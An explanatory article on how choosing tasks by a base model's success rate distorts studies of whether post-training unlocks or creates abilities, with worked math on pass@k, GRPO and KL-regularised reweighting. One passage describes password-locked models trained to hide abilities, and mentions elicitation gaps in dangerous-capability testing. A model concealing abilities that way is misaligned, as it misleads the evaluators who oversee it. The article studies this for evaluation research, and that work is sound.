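# Task selection bias in studies of what post-training does to models

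## Base models, post-training and what counts as having an ability

Developers build a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The result is a base model, a program that continues text. All later training is post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests.

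Post-training can make a model reliable at something it could already do occasionally, or it can give the model an ability it lacked. Task selection bias is an error in studies that try to measure how much of each occurs. It arises when researchers choose tasks, openly or in effect, by how often the base model already solves them, and then apply the result to other tasks.

### From base model to assistant

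*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models it compares had the answer, George W. Bush. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, gives his name and then continues through the governor of Florida and an online gambling law to the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

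Developers use several kinds of post-training, usually one after another, and the kinds differ mainly in the signal that drives the learning.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from questions paired with good answers. It learns to reproduce the answers token by token, much as in pre-training. To make InstructGPT, an early assistant, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers.

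In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, so no example answers are needed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on these rankings then scored GPT-3's answers to about 31,000 further prompts. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

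Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes rewarding the model on mathematics problems only if its answer is correct. For code, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes checking whether the program passes its tests. This signal is more objective than human preference, but it is available only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

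Safety tuning is defined by its purpose and uses the same techniques as other post-training. Developers may fine-tune a model on example refusals, or run RLHF with raters who give harmful answers lower scores. OpenAI noted in its 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, so it has to learn to refuse some instructions.

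### Base success rate and pass@k

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The base success rate is the probability that one sampled answer from the base model solves a given task. This rate depends on the task, the model, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is.

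The probability that a single sample from a model solves a problem varies widely from one problem to the next. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems. They print three of the problems, on which a single sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one sample each, and 70.2% at least once with 100 samples each.

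The second figure is a pass@k score, here with k = 100. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Ten samples give an 84% chance of at least one correct program for the problem with p = 0.17, but even a hundred samples give only a 39% chance for the one with p = 0.005.

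Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The obvious way is to take the observed share of correct answers and put it into the formula. Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased. They instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem, two of them correct, and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five answers from the ten, and 56 ways to choose five from the eight wrong ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 0.67. That method comes out too low on average, because the pass@k curve flattens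 as p rises, and an overestimate of p therefore adds less than an equal underestimate takes away.

Studies usually report the average of such scores over a whole benchmark, which can hide scores that moved in opposite directions. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) prove that average first-try accuracy can rise while average pass@k falls. For example, suppose the base model solves one problem half the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and zero. Average first-try accuracy rises from 27.5% to 50%, while average pass@100 falls from above 99% to 50%.

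### What it means to say that a model can do something

The claim that a model "can" solve a problem has at least three meanings. The strictest is that the model always or nearly always solves it on the first try. A less reliable model is of little use to someone who receives one answer and cannot check it.

In a looser sense, a model has an ability if it succeeds at least once in many tries. Kim and colleagues reserve the word "capability" for this sense, which is useful when a program can pick out the right answer from many wrong ones. In principle, a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so it could do everything with unlimited tries. A usable definition therefore needs a cut-off. Kim and colleagues draw 256 samples per question. If all of them fail, they conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1.2%, which does not show that it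 is zero.

In the loosest sense, a model has an ability if it succeeds after a little training. Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied models trained to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore such an ability in full without the password, so it seems natural to say that the model had the ability all along. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that definition, a tester who did not know the password and had no success with steering would have to classify the hidden ability as absent. The two definitions can therefore conflict about the same model, and a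 good part of the disagreement over what post-training does is about what counts as having an ability.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a system has an ability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", an account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts for machine learning. The account depends heavily on what counts as trying, since a model may fail at a task without having attempted it in any useful sense.

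That possibility is why ability is separated from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines abilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical difference. More of an ability never hurts, so the paper models its effect on success as a curve that only rises. With a propensity such as risk aversion, too little makes a system reckless and too much paralyses it, so the curve rises to a best range in the middle and then falls. The paper also describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender, and therefore produces poor schedules that it has the skill to avoid.

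Base models often fail because of propensity rather than ability. Lambert mentions that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may simply continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, which a marking program would record as a wrong answer. Suppose a base model attempts an answer in only 30% of samples and is right in 90% of those. Its success rate is 27%. If fine-tuning only makes it attempt an answer every time, the rate rises to 90%, though the model knows no more geography than before. Safety tuning can have the opposite effect, since a model that refuses every request of a certain kind scores zero on those requests but may have lost no ability. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities worry about the resulting elicitation gap, the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning.

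### Unlocking and instilling

Unlocking means taking an ability the base model already has and making it reliable. Many papers call this elicitation or sharpening. Instilling means giving a model an ability it lacked, which is usually called creation, teaching or acquisition.

Post-training can raise a model's test score by giving it a new ability or by making it more reliable at using one it already has. Suppose two pupils each get four questions out of ten right on an arithmetic test. Anna knows long division but works carelessly, and would get a different four right if she sat the test again. Ben has never learned long division and would get the same four right every time, because those are the only questions that don't require it. After a week of tutoring, both score eight, Anna because she has learned to check her work and Ben because he has learned to divide. To tell the two cases apart,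 one would need each pupil's answers to every question over several sittings before the tutoring. If each pupil's test had included only questions that pupil got right at least sometimes before the tutoring, Ben's would have left out the division problems, and his progress would not have shown.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the distinction more precisely. They call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples and search its "accessible support". Training that shifts probability within this set is unlocking, and training that enlarges the set is instilling. On their account, the training method alone does not determine which of the two happens. SFT on answers from a stronger model can pass on behaviour that the base model would hardly ever have produced, while reinforcement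 learning may only amplify behaviour that the base model could already produce.

Their argument about reinforcement learning rests on a known result. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. With such a penalty, the best attainable probability of an answer y is proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β),

where p₀(y) is the base model's probability for that answer, R(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Take a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with β = 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000. A base success rate of 1% becomes 99.6%. A base success rate of one in a billion becomes 0.002%, which nobody would notice. The same procedure looks like a revolution on one task and like a failure on the other, and in both cases it has only reweighted what the base model could produce.

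It is less clear how far this applies to real training. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a training update changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one problem can change the answers to another. Lambert also lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty.

A harder problem is that the distinction between instilling an ability and unlocking one depends on how many tries the base model gets. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a problem with five independent steps, each of which the base model gets right 30% of the time. The model completes all five about 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. The paper treats a problem as beyond a model when 128 samples contain no success, and as within its reach when at least one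 sample in eight succeeds. The base model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 times, in which case the training counts as having created a new ability, even though it only improved five existing ones. In a thousand tries, the base model has a 91% chance of at least one success, which would make the same change count as unlocking. A claim that post-training instilled an ability therefore means little without the number of tries the base model was allowed.

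Researchers at first tended to think that post-training unlocks abilities the base model already has. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its procedure could be thought of as one that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. The superficial alignment hypothesis generalised this a year later to the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pre-training. Lambert calls that hypothesis wrong, because post-training can change far more than style, but he has proposed a related "elicitation theory", in which the base model is like the chassis of a Formula 1 car and post-training is like the season's work on everything around it. He expects even this theory to hold only for lighter post-training recipes. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, used about 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning, roughly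 5% of the 2.8 million used for pre-training, and the scale of post-training has grown a great deal since. The share of compute is weak evidence in any case, since brief training can teach a model something new if the examples contain it.

Better evidence has to come from tasks, but the tasks in the literature are an unrepresentative sample. RLVR trains a model on the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or always fails. According to Lambert, many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. That filter applies to training problems, but the choice of models and benchmarks often has a similar effect on testing. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that several surprising claims about reinforcement learning rest largely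 on one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, working on mathematics. They found that before any reinforcement learning, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but 1.5% on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles.

A model that starts at 40% accuracy can improve a lot without learning to do anything new. If the base model already solves nearly all the tasks in the evidence some of the time, we may be able to conclude little from them about tasks it hardly ever solves.

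## How choosing tasks by the base model's success rate distorts the result

How much post-training improves a model on a task depends on how often the base model solved that task. A success rate of 90% can rise by at most 10 percentage points, while a rate of 30% can rise by up to 70. The average improvement on a benchmark therefore depends on both the training and how hard the benchmark was for the base model.

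Let Δ(p) be the average change in success rate on tasks with base success rate p, and let w(p) be the share of such tasks in a study. The study measures the sum of w(p) · Δ(p) over all values of p. This result also applies to another set of tasks if that set has the same mix of difficulties, or if Δ is the same at every p. If the mix differs, a reader can estimate Δ for each band of p and reweight the estimates to match the new mix, as long as the study includes tasks in every band. Any estimate for a band with no tasks is an extrapolation.

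The correction also assumes that tasks with the same p respond alike to post-training. They may not, especially near p = 0, where one task may require knowledge the base model lacks and another may only require the model to format its answer differently.

### The same problem in university admissions

A closely related error occurs in research on entrance examinations. A university has the test scores of all its applicants, but it sees later grades only for those it admits. The admitted students' scores lie close together, so the correlation between scores and grades is weaker among them than it would be among all applicants, an effect called range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the students who passed it.

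Selection can be direct or indirect. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives Austrian medical schools as an example of direct selection, because they admit students on an entrance examination alone. Selection is indirect when a university uses something else that is correlated with the test score or with later success. Researchers select directly on p, the base model's success rate, when they sample the model and keep the problems it sometimes solves. If they instead pick competition mathematics because models do well at it, they are selecting indirectly and may never have measured p.

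Task selection differs from university admissions in that the missing results can still be measured. A university can't find out what grades a rejected applicant would have earned there, but researchers can still run the trained model on a discarded problem, which takes only computing time.

The task studies also have a problem separate from range restriction. They usually measure the effect of training as the success rate after training minus the rate before, so selecting tasks by the earlier rate means selecting on part of the outcome. Suppose researchers keep every problem that the base model solves at least once in eight tries. A problem with p = 0.05 has a 34% chance of being kept, and if it is kept, its recorded success rate is at least 12.5%. A second test of the same model would probably give a lower rate, and if the model is trained between the two tests, the drop looks like damage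 from training. Problems that the base model failed all eight times show the reverse, an apparent gain without any learning. This effect is regression to the mean, and researchers can remove it by sampling the base model again after selection and using the new samples as the baseline.

*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* describes a subtler distortion, which can arise even when the selected group covers the full range of scores. Applicants with poor test scores tend to be admitted only if they are strong in other ways, so scores may seem not to matter among admitted students. The same can happen with a benchmark if its makers keep only problems that some model has solved. Problems from an unfamiliar field will then be included mainly when they are easy in other ways, so unfamiliar fields will look no harder for models than familiar ones.

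### Benchmarks with little headroom

Base success rates influence which benchmarks researchers choose, even when nobody filters individual problems. A benchmark on which every model scores zero gives flat curves and can't be used to rank methods, so researchers have good reason to avoid it. RLVR also suits mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers, and developers have included a lot of both in pre-training.

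On such benchmarks, a pass@k score with large k starts near its ceiling. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@128 on that problem is 1 − 0.95^128, or about 0.999. Training that raises this success rate to 100% increases pass@1 by 95 points and pass@128 by about a tenth of a point. On a benchmark made up of such problems, the trained model's pass@128 can be barely higher than the base model's, but it can be much lower.

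Some published benchmarks leave almost no room for measurable improvement. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several models before and after RLVR, counting a question as solved if at least one of many answers was correct. With 8,192 answers per question, a starting model of only 1.5 billion parameters solved all 40 questions in AMC23, a set of competition problems, and 99.6% of the 500 questions in MATH500. By this measure, the model could not have improved on AMC23 and could have gained at most two questions on MATH500.

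### What GRPO can learn from

Selection also happens inside the training algorithm. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and many later RLVR projects use it or a variant of it. The model writes a group of G answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

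Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a group's answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, which is why a model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. The chance that a group contains at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

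With G = 16, a problem with a success rate of p = 0.5 has a 99.997% chance of contributing to an update on each pass through the training problems. The chance is 14.9% at p = 0.01 and 1.6% at p = 0.001. If p stays at 0.001 for ten passes, the problem has about a 15% chance of contributing to at least one update.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) writes the same expression as pass@G minus the probability that all G answers are correct. For a hard problem, the second term is practically zero, so the chance that the problem provides any signal is just the model's pass@G. The algorithm can therefore learn directly only from problems that the model already solves within G tries.

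A mixed group does not always have the same influence. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of the G answers are correct, the update is the contrast between the right and the wrong answers multiplied by

√(k(G − k)) / G.

This factor is 0.5 when eight of sixteen answers are right and 0.24 when only one is. Hard problems seldom produce a mixed group, and the factor gives them less weight when they do. Bay and Yearick also calculate that a group needs 11 answers at p = 0.5, and 69 at p = 0.05, to provide on average 95% of the signal of an unlimited group.

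Problems without a signal make up a large part of ordinary training sets. On Big-Math, a collection of more than 215,000 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick find that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. For 51.4% of the problems, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect.

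Developers don't want to spend compute on answers that teach the model nothing. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples more problems than it needs and generates 16 answers to each. It drops every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of problems with both right and wrong answers. Adding this filter as the last of several changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, from 42 to 50.

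GRPO's preference for problems of middling difficulty comes from its comparison within a group, and the filter makes that preference visible. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) is therefore slightly off in saying that the filter biases training toward a narrow band of these problems. The dropped groups would have contributed nothing anyway, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* includes a proof that dropping them only rescales the training objective, without changing how much one problem counts relative to another. The filter may still matter within a problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that on hard problems it greatly increases the average penalty on wrong answers but hardly changes the average reward for the rare right ones.

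Other methods select tasks more openly, and Koyluoglu surveys many of them. Echoverse, for computer-use agents, keeps tasks that the agent completes in one, two or three out of four attempts. In Absolute Zero, one part of the system generates problems for another part to solve, and it gets no reward for a problem that the solver never gets right. Koyluoglu's own method predicts which problems will give mixed results and trains mostly on those. It increased the improvement from training by about a third, and the share of problems that the model solved in all 16 test attempts grew mainly among those of medium difficulty. Someone studying such a model could easily conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at what they can already do. That would be true of this training, which concentrated on problems that the model could already solve some of the time.

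The calculations so far treat p as fixed, but it changes as the model learns from other problems. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of queries gave no mixed groups at first but gave some later in training. The model may therefore learn to solve a problem that it can't solve at first, provided the developers have not deleted it.

### What reweighting does at each success rate

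Suppose the sampling problem disappeared and training could use the exact probability of every answer. The base success rate would still matter under a penalty for drifting away from the base model, and the reweighting formula given earlier can be derived in a few steps. For one prompt, training with the penalty looks for the distribution q over answers y that maximises

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p₀(y)).

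The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the base model's distribution p₀.

To find the best q, consider moving a little probability from one answer to another. Adding to q(y) changes the objective at the rate R(y) − β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) − β. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability to the answer with the higher rate would improve the result. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for q(y) gives

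q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With rewards of 1 and 0, training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). The earlier example used β = 0.1. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.2, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. The table shows the effect of this factor at different base success rates, along with the base model's pass@128 and the chance that a group of 16 gives a signal.

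| Base success rate | Base pass@128 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 | Success rate after reweighting, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 81% | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 99.997% | 0.993 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 56% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.002% | 0.0001 |

The gain is greatest for a problem that the base model solves about 8% of the time, which rises to 92%. It shrinks towards both ends of the scale, and is only about a hundredth of a percentage point for a problem that the base model solves one time in a million. An experimenter who tested only problems with p between 0.05 and 0.5 would report average gains of 50 to 85 percentage points and might wrongly expect similar gains on harder problems.

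GRPO departs from this formula because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealised GRPO that uses each problem's exact success rate. After each round, the odds of success are about exp(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))) times the original model's odds, where p is the success rate in the previous round. With β = 0.2, the first round multiplies the odds by e¹⁰ for a problem at p = 0.5 and by about e⁵⁰ for one at p = 0.01. Even at p = one in a million, success would become nearly certain.

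This does not happen in practice, because GRPO has to estimate the success rate from a handful of answers. With groups of 16 answers, the model solves the one-in-a-million problem about once in 62,500 visits. The penalty β is therefore not the main obstacle to learning very hard problems with GRPO. *DAPO* drops the penalty and still needs at least one correct answer in the group.

### Accessible support and the "invisible leash"

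The argument that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its base model starts from the support of a distribution, which is the set of answers with a probability above zero. The reweighting formula multiplies p₀(y) by a finite number, so if p₀(y) is zero, the result is also zero. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit, the "leash" in their title, for training that learns only from the model's own samples. If the base model gives a correct solution zero probability, RLVR cannot lead the model to produce it.

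A language model ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and gives every token a positive value. The probability of an answer is therefore never exactly zero, so the theorem excludes nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace support with "empirical support", the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold such as one in ten thousand.

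With that change, the argument is no longer certain, because training can raise an answer's probability above a threshold. They give a bound on how much probability training can move to answers below the threshold, but the bound is weak. With no added exploration and the 148-fold factor from the example above, it rules something out only if the KL divergence from the base model is below about 0.00002. Raising the success rate on a single problem from 50% to 99.3% already takes a divergence of 0.65. They also show that ideal reweighting can make solutions already in the base model's tail practical to reach. The leash is therefore a claim about what RLVR usually does with a limited number of samples, and it has to be tested empirically.

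Li and Liu also reject strict support as too weak, for the same reason. They divide post-training into four regimes using accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce within a realistic budget. They explicitly describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it.

In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already often behaves as desired, and the training data contain many examples of that behavior. Much format and style training fits this description. In these cases, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may have much the same effect.

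Tail reweighting concerns behaviour that rarely appears in one sample but does appear in many. Wu and colleagues give an example using dice problems. The starting model solved none of the problems in four tries each, 32% in 128 tries and all of them in 8,192. After RLVR, it solved 82% in four tries. Li and Liu warn that researchers can easily mistake such a jump for a new ability. By their formula, with β = 0.2, a correct answer can overtake any wrong answer that was up to 148 times as common.

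Barrier-crossing discovery is needed when success depends on a long series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling almost never succeeds. For such tasks, Li and Liu expect progress from methods that change how the model produces its attempts, such as search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. They accept that reinforcement learning can help create an ability here, as one part of a larger system.

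In the last regime, the unsupported one, neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts contain the behaviour. No optimiser can amplify behaviour that never occurs, so the model needs new information.

The line between a tail and a barrier is not sharp. A base model solves the five-step problem described earlier 0.24% of the time, so the problem lies in the tail for anyone who can make a few hundred attempts. If the same kind of problem had twenty such steps, the success rate would be about three in a hundred billion, and the problem would lie behind a barrier.

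In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues record whether the model found a correct answer to each question before training, after training, both times or neither time. In every total they report for a model, more questions were lost (solved only before training) than gained (solved only after). The most striking case is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had unusually long RLVR training. It lost 56 questions and gained 5 on the mathematics benchmarks.

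These totals depend heavily on how many questions the starting model had already solved, because a model can lose only those and gain only the rest. ProRL's starting model had solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions, leaving only 136 to gain. ProRL lost 4.0% of the questions it could have lost and gained 3.7% of those it could have gained. In the paper's figures for a small OLMo 2 model, where the starting model solved little more than half of the questions, the loss of 104 questions and the gain of 83 are rates of 12.0% and 12.2%. Across all the benchmarks, AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained at a higher rate than it lost, 4.4% against 2.0%. Outside mathematics, ProRL did lose at a clearly higher rate than it gained, 9.3% against 4.4%.

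The counts fairly measure whether these models can now solve more or fewer of these particular questions, but they are a poor guide to whether RLVR tends to destroy abilities faster than it adds them, because the starting model could already solve most of the questions. The rates are also imperfect, because some unsolved questions may have no route to a correct answer, which lowers the rate of gains, and some questions change category by chance. A question with a success rate of 0.3% has a 54% chance of at least one success in 256 tries, so it can easily count as lost or gained when the model hasn't changed. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about one in 2,700.

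The losses also show a limit of the reweighting theory. Wu and colleagues prove that under the ideal formula, expected pass@k cannot fall for any k, because every problem's success rate stays the same or rises. Real models do get worse at some problems, so the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the weights that all problems share or the small number of answers behind each update. If shared weights can make a model worse at problems it was not practising, the formula gives no reason to rule out that they can also make it better at problems it could not solve.

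### A benchmark of 100 problems

A hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems shows how much task selection can change the conclusion. The base model has a 0.3 chance of solving each of 80 problems and almost never solves the other 20. Training raises the success rate to 0.9 on 60 of the 80 and lowers it to 0 on the rest of the 80. It also raises the rate to 0.05 on the 20 problems the base model almost never solved.

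| Problems | pass@1, before and after | pass@16, before and after | pass@128, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that improved | 0.30 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| 20 that the model lost | 0.30 → 0 | 1.00 → 0 | 1.00 → 0 |
| 20 that the base model never solved | 0 → 0.05 | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 1.00 |
| All 100 | 0.24 → 0.55 | 0.80 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Only the 80 that the base model solved | 0.30 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.75 |

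Researchers who test all 100 problems and report pass@128 find no change, because the 20 problems gained offset the 20 lost. They may conclude that training only made the model more reliable. If they stop at 16 tries, they find that training reduced what the model can do, because the model solves the newly learned problems too rarely for all of them to show up. Researchers who first remove the problems that the base model never solved find a fall from 1.00 to 0.75 at 128 tries. More sampling would not change their conclusion, because all the gains are among the problems they removed. This is a concern for comparisons of pass@k curves before and after training, including the well-known one by Yue and colleagues.

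Averages hide turnover in real data too. In *The Invisible Leash*, the small OLMo 2 model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, fell from 49.9% to 49.3%. The model solved 47 problems it hadn't solved before and no longer solved 51 others, a net loss of four. Chance probably accounts for some of these changes.

A table of results for each problem before and after training would show which problems the model started solving and which it stopped solving, without any extra evaluation. It would not show how training affected problems that were never in the benchmark.

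### When selection flatters the training

Leaving out the problems that a base model never solves can also make training look more effective than it is. If training in the example instead raised the success rate on all 80 solvable problems from 0.3 to 0.9 and did nothing for the other 20, the average gain would be 60 points on the 80 problems and 48 points on the full set. With 20 solvable problems and 80 unsolvable ones, the gain would still be 60 points on the selected problems but only 12 on the full set. The 60-point figure is correct for the selected problems, but a developer who relied on it for harder work would expect much too large a gain.

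*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) shows such a failure because its experiments kept the hard problems. It calls problems with a success rate near zero the "dead zone". A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's set of hard problems within 16 tries, and many of the hard training problems gave no signal. Giving the model the first part of a worked solution made a good share of those training problems learnable. Keeping only problems with mixed results would have hidden both the failure and the remedy.

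In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many tries a model needed, up to 256, and kept those it never solved as a separate group. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after many tries and ten slightly too hard for it to solve. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to all twenty, then applied GRPO. Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

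The result shows that a pass@256 score that hardly moves under ordinary RLVR can rise when training includes help with problems the model could not solve. It does not show that reward alone can give a model a new ability, because the worked solutions contained information that the models' own attempts had not produced. If the test had included only problems that the starting model had solved within 256 tries, neither method could have raised the score, because it would have started at 100%.

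## Studies that adapt a base model with very little: the superficial alignment hypothesis

A very small change to a base model can't contain much knowledge, so if it is enough to produce a good assistant, most of what the assistant knows must come from pre-training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model gets what it knows and can do "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it which formats to use with people. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

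The hypothesis makes two claims, that abilities come from pre-training and that post-training mostly adds style. A study can support one of these claims and provide evidence against the other.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into studies that adapt a model with few examples, studies that change few of its parameters, and studies that use only a prompt.

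### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. They used no reinforcement learning.

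The test used 300 open-ended prompts, such as requests for parenting advice or a recipe. The researchers wrote 230 of them and took 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and chose the better one or neither. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. More data of the same kind did not seem to help. ChatGPT graded the responses of a smaller model, and the grades stayed flat when the researchers trained that model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers.

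The result dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model and post-training focused mostly on chat. It surprised people because other developers were using tens of thousands of examples, or even millions, to achieve similar results.

Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with five other assistants but not with LLaMA 65B without fine-tuning, so the study doesn't show how often the base model already succeeded on these prompts. The prompts suggest that its success rate was not near zero. They ask for things like recipes and advice, which are common on the web, and a model trained on a large part of the web can write more of them.

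### Three examples in a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did measure the starting point. Their method, URIAL, leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts general instructions for an assistant and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total, before the user's request. The sample answers restate the question in a friendly way, go through numbered points and finish with a short summary.

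The researchers used 1,000 test requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five aspects, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B with a plain template that only marks where the request ends and the answer begins, for the same model with URIAL, and for Meta's chat version, which was trained with RLHF.

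| Aspect | Base model, plain template | Base model with URIAL | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| Clarity | 4.31 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
| Factuality | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Depth | 3.19 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| Engagement | 3.50 | 4.85 | 4.75 |
| Safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| Average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Safety accounts for about 41% of the rise in the average. One of the three sample exchanges is a careful reply to someone who wants to torture a friend over stolen money, and after reading it the model usually answers other harmful requests with similar care, which is a change in propensity. On the other aspects the base model already scored in the middle of the scale or above, so these tasks were unlikely to expose a missing ability. Lin and colleagues also say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning, and in their own breakdown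 open models do poorly on code and mathematics with or without URIAL.

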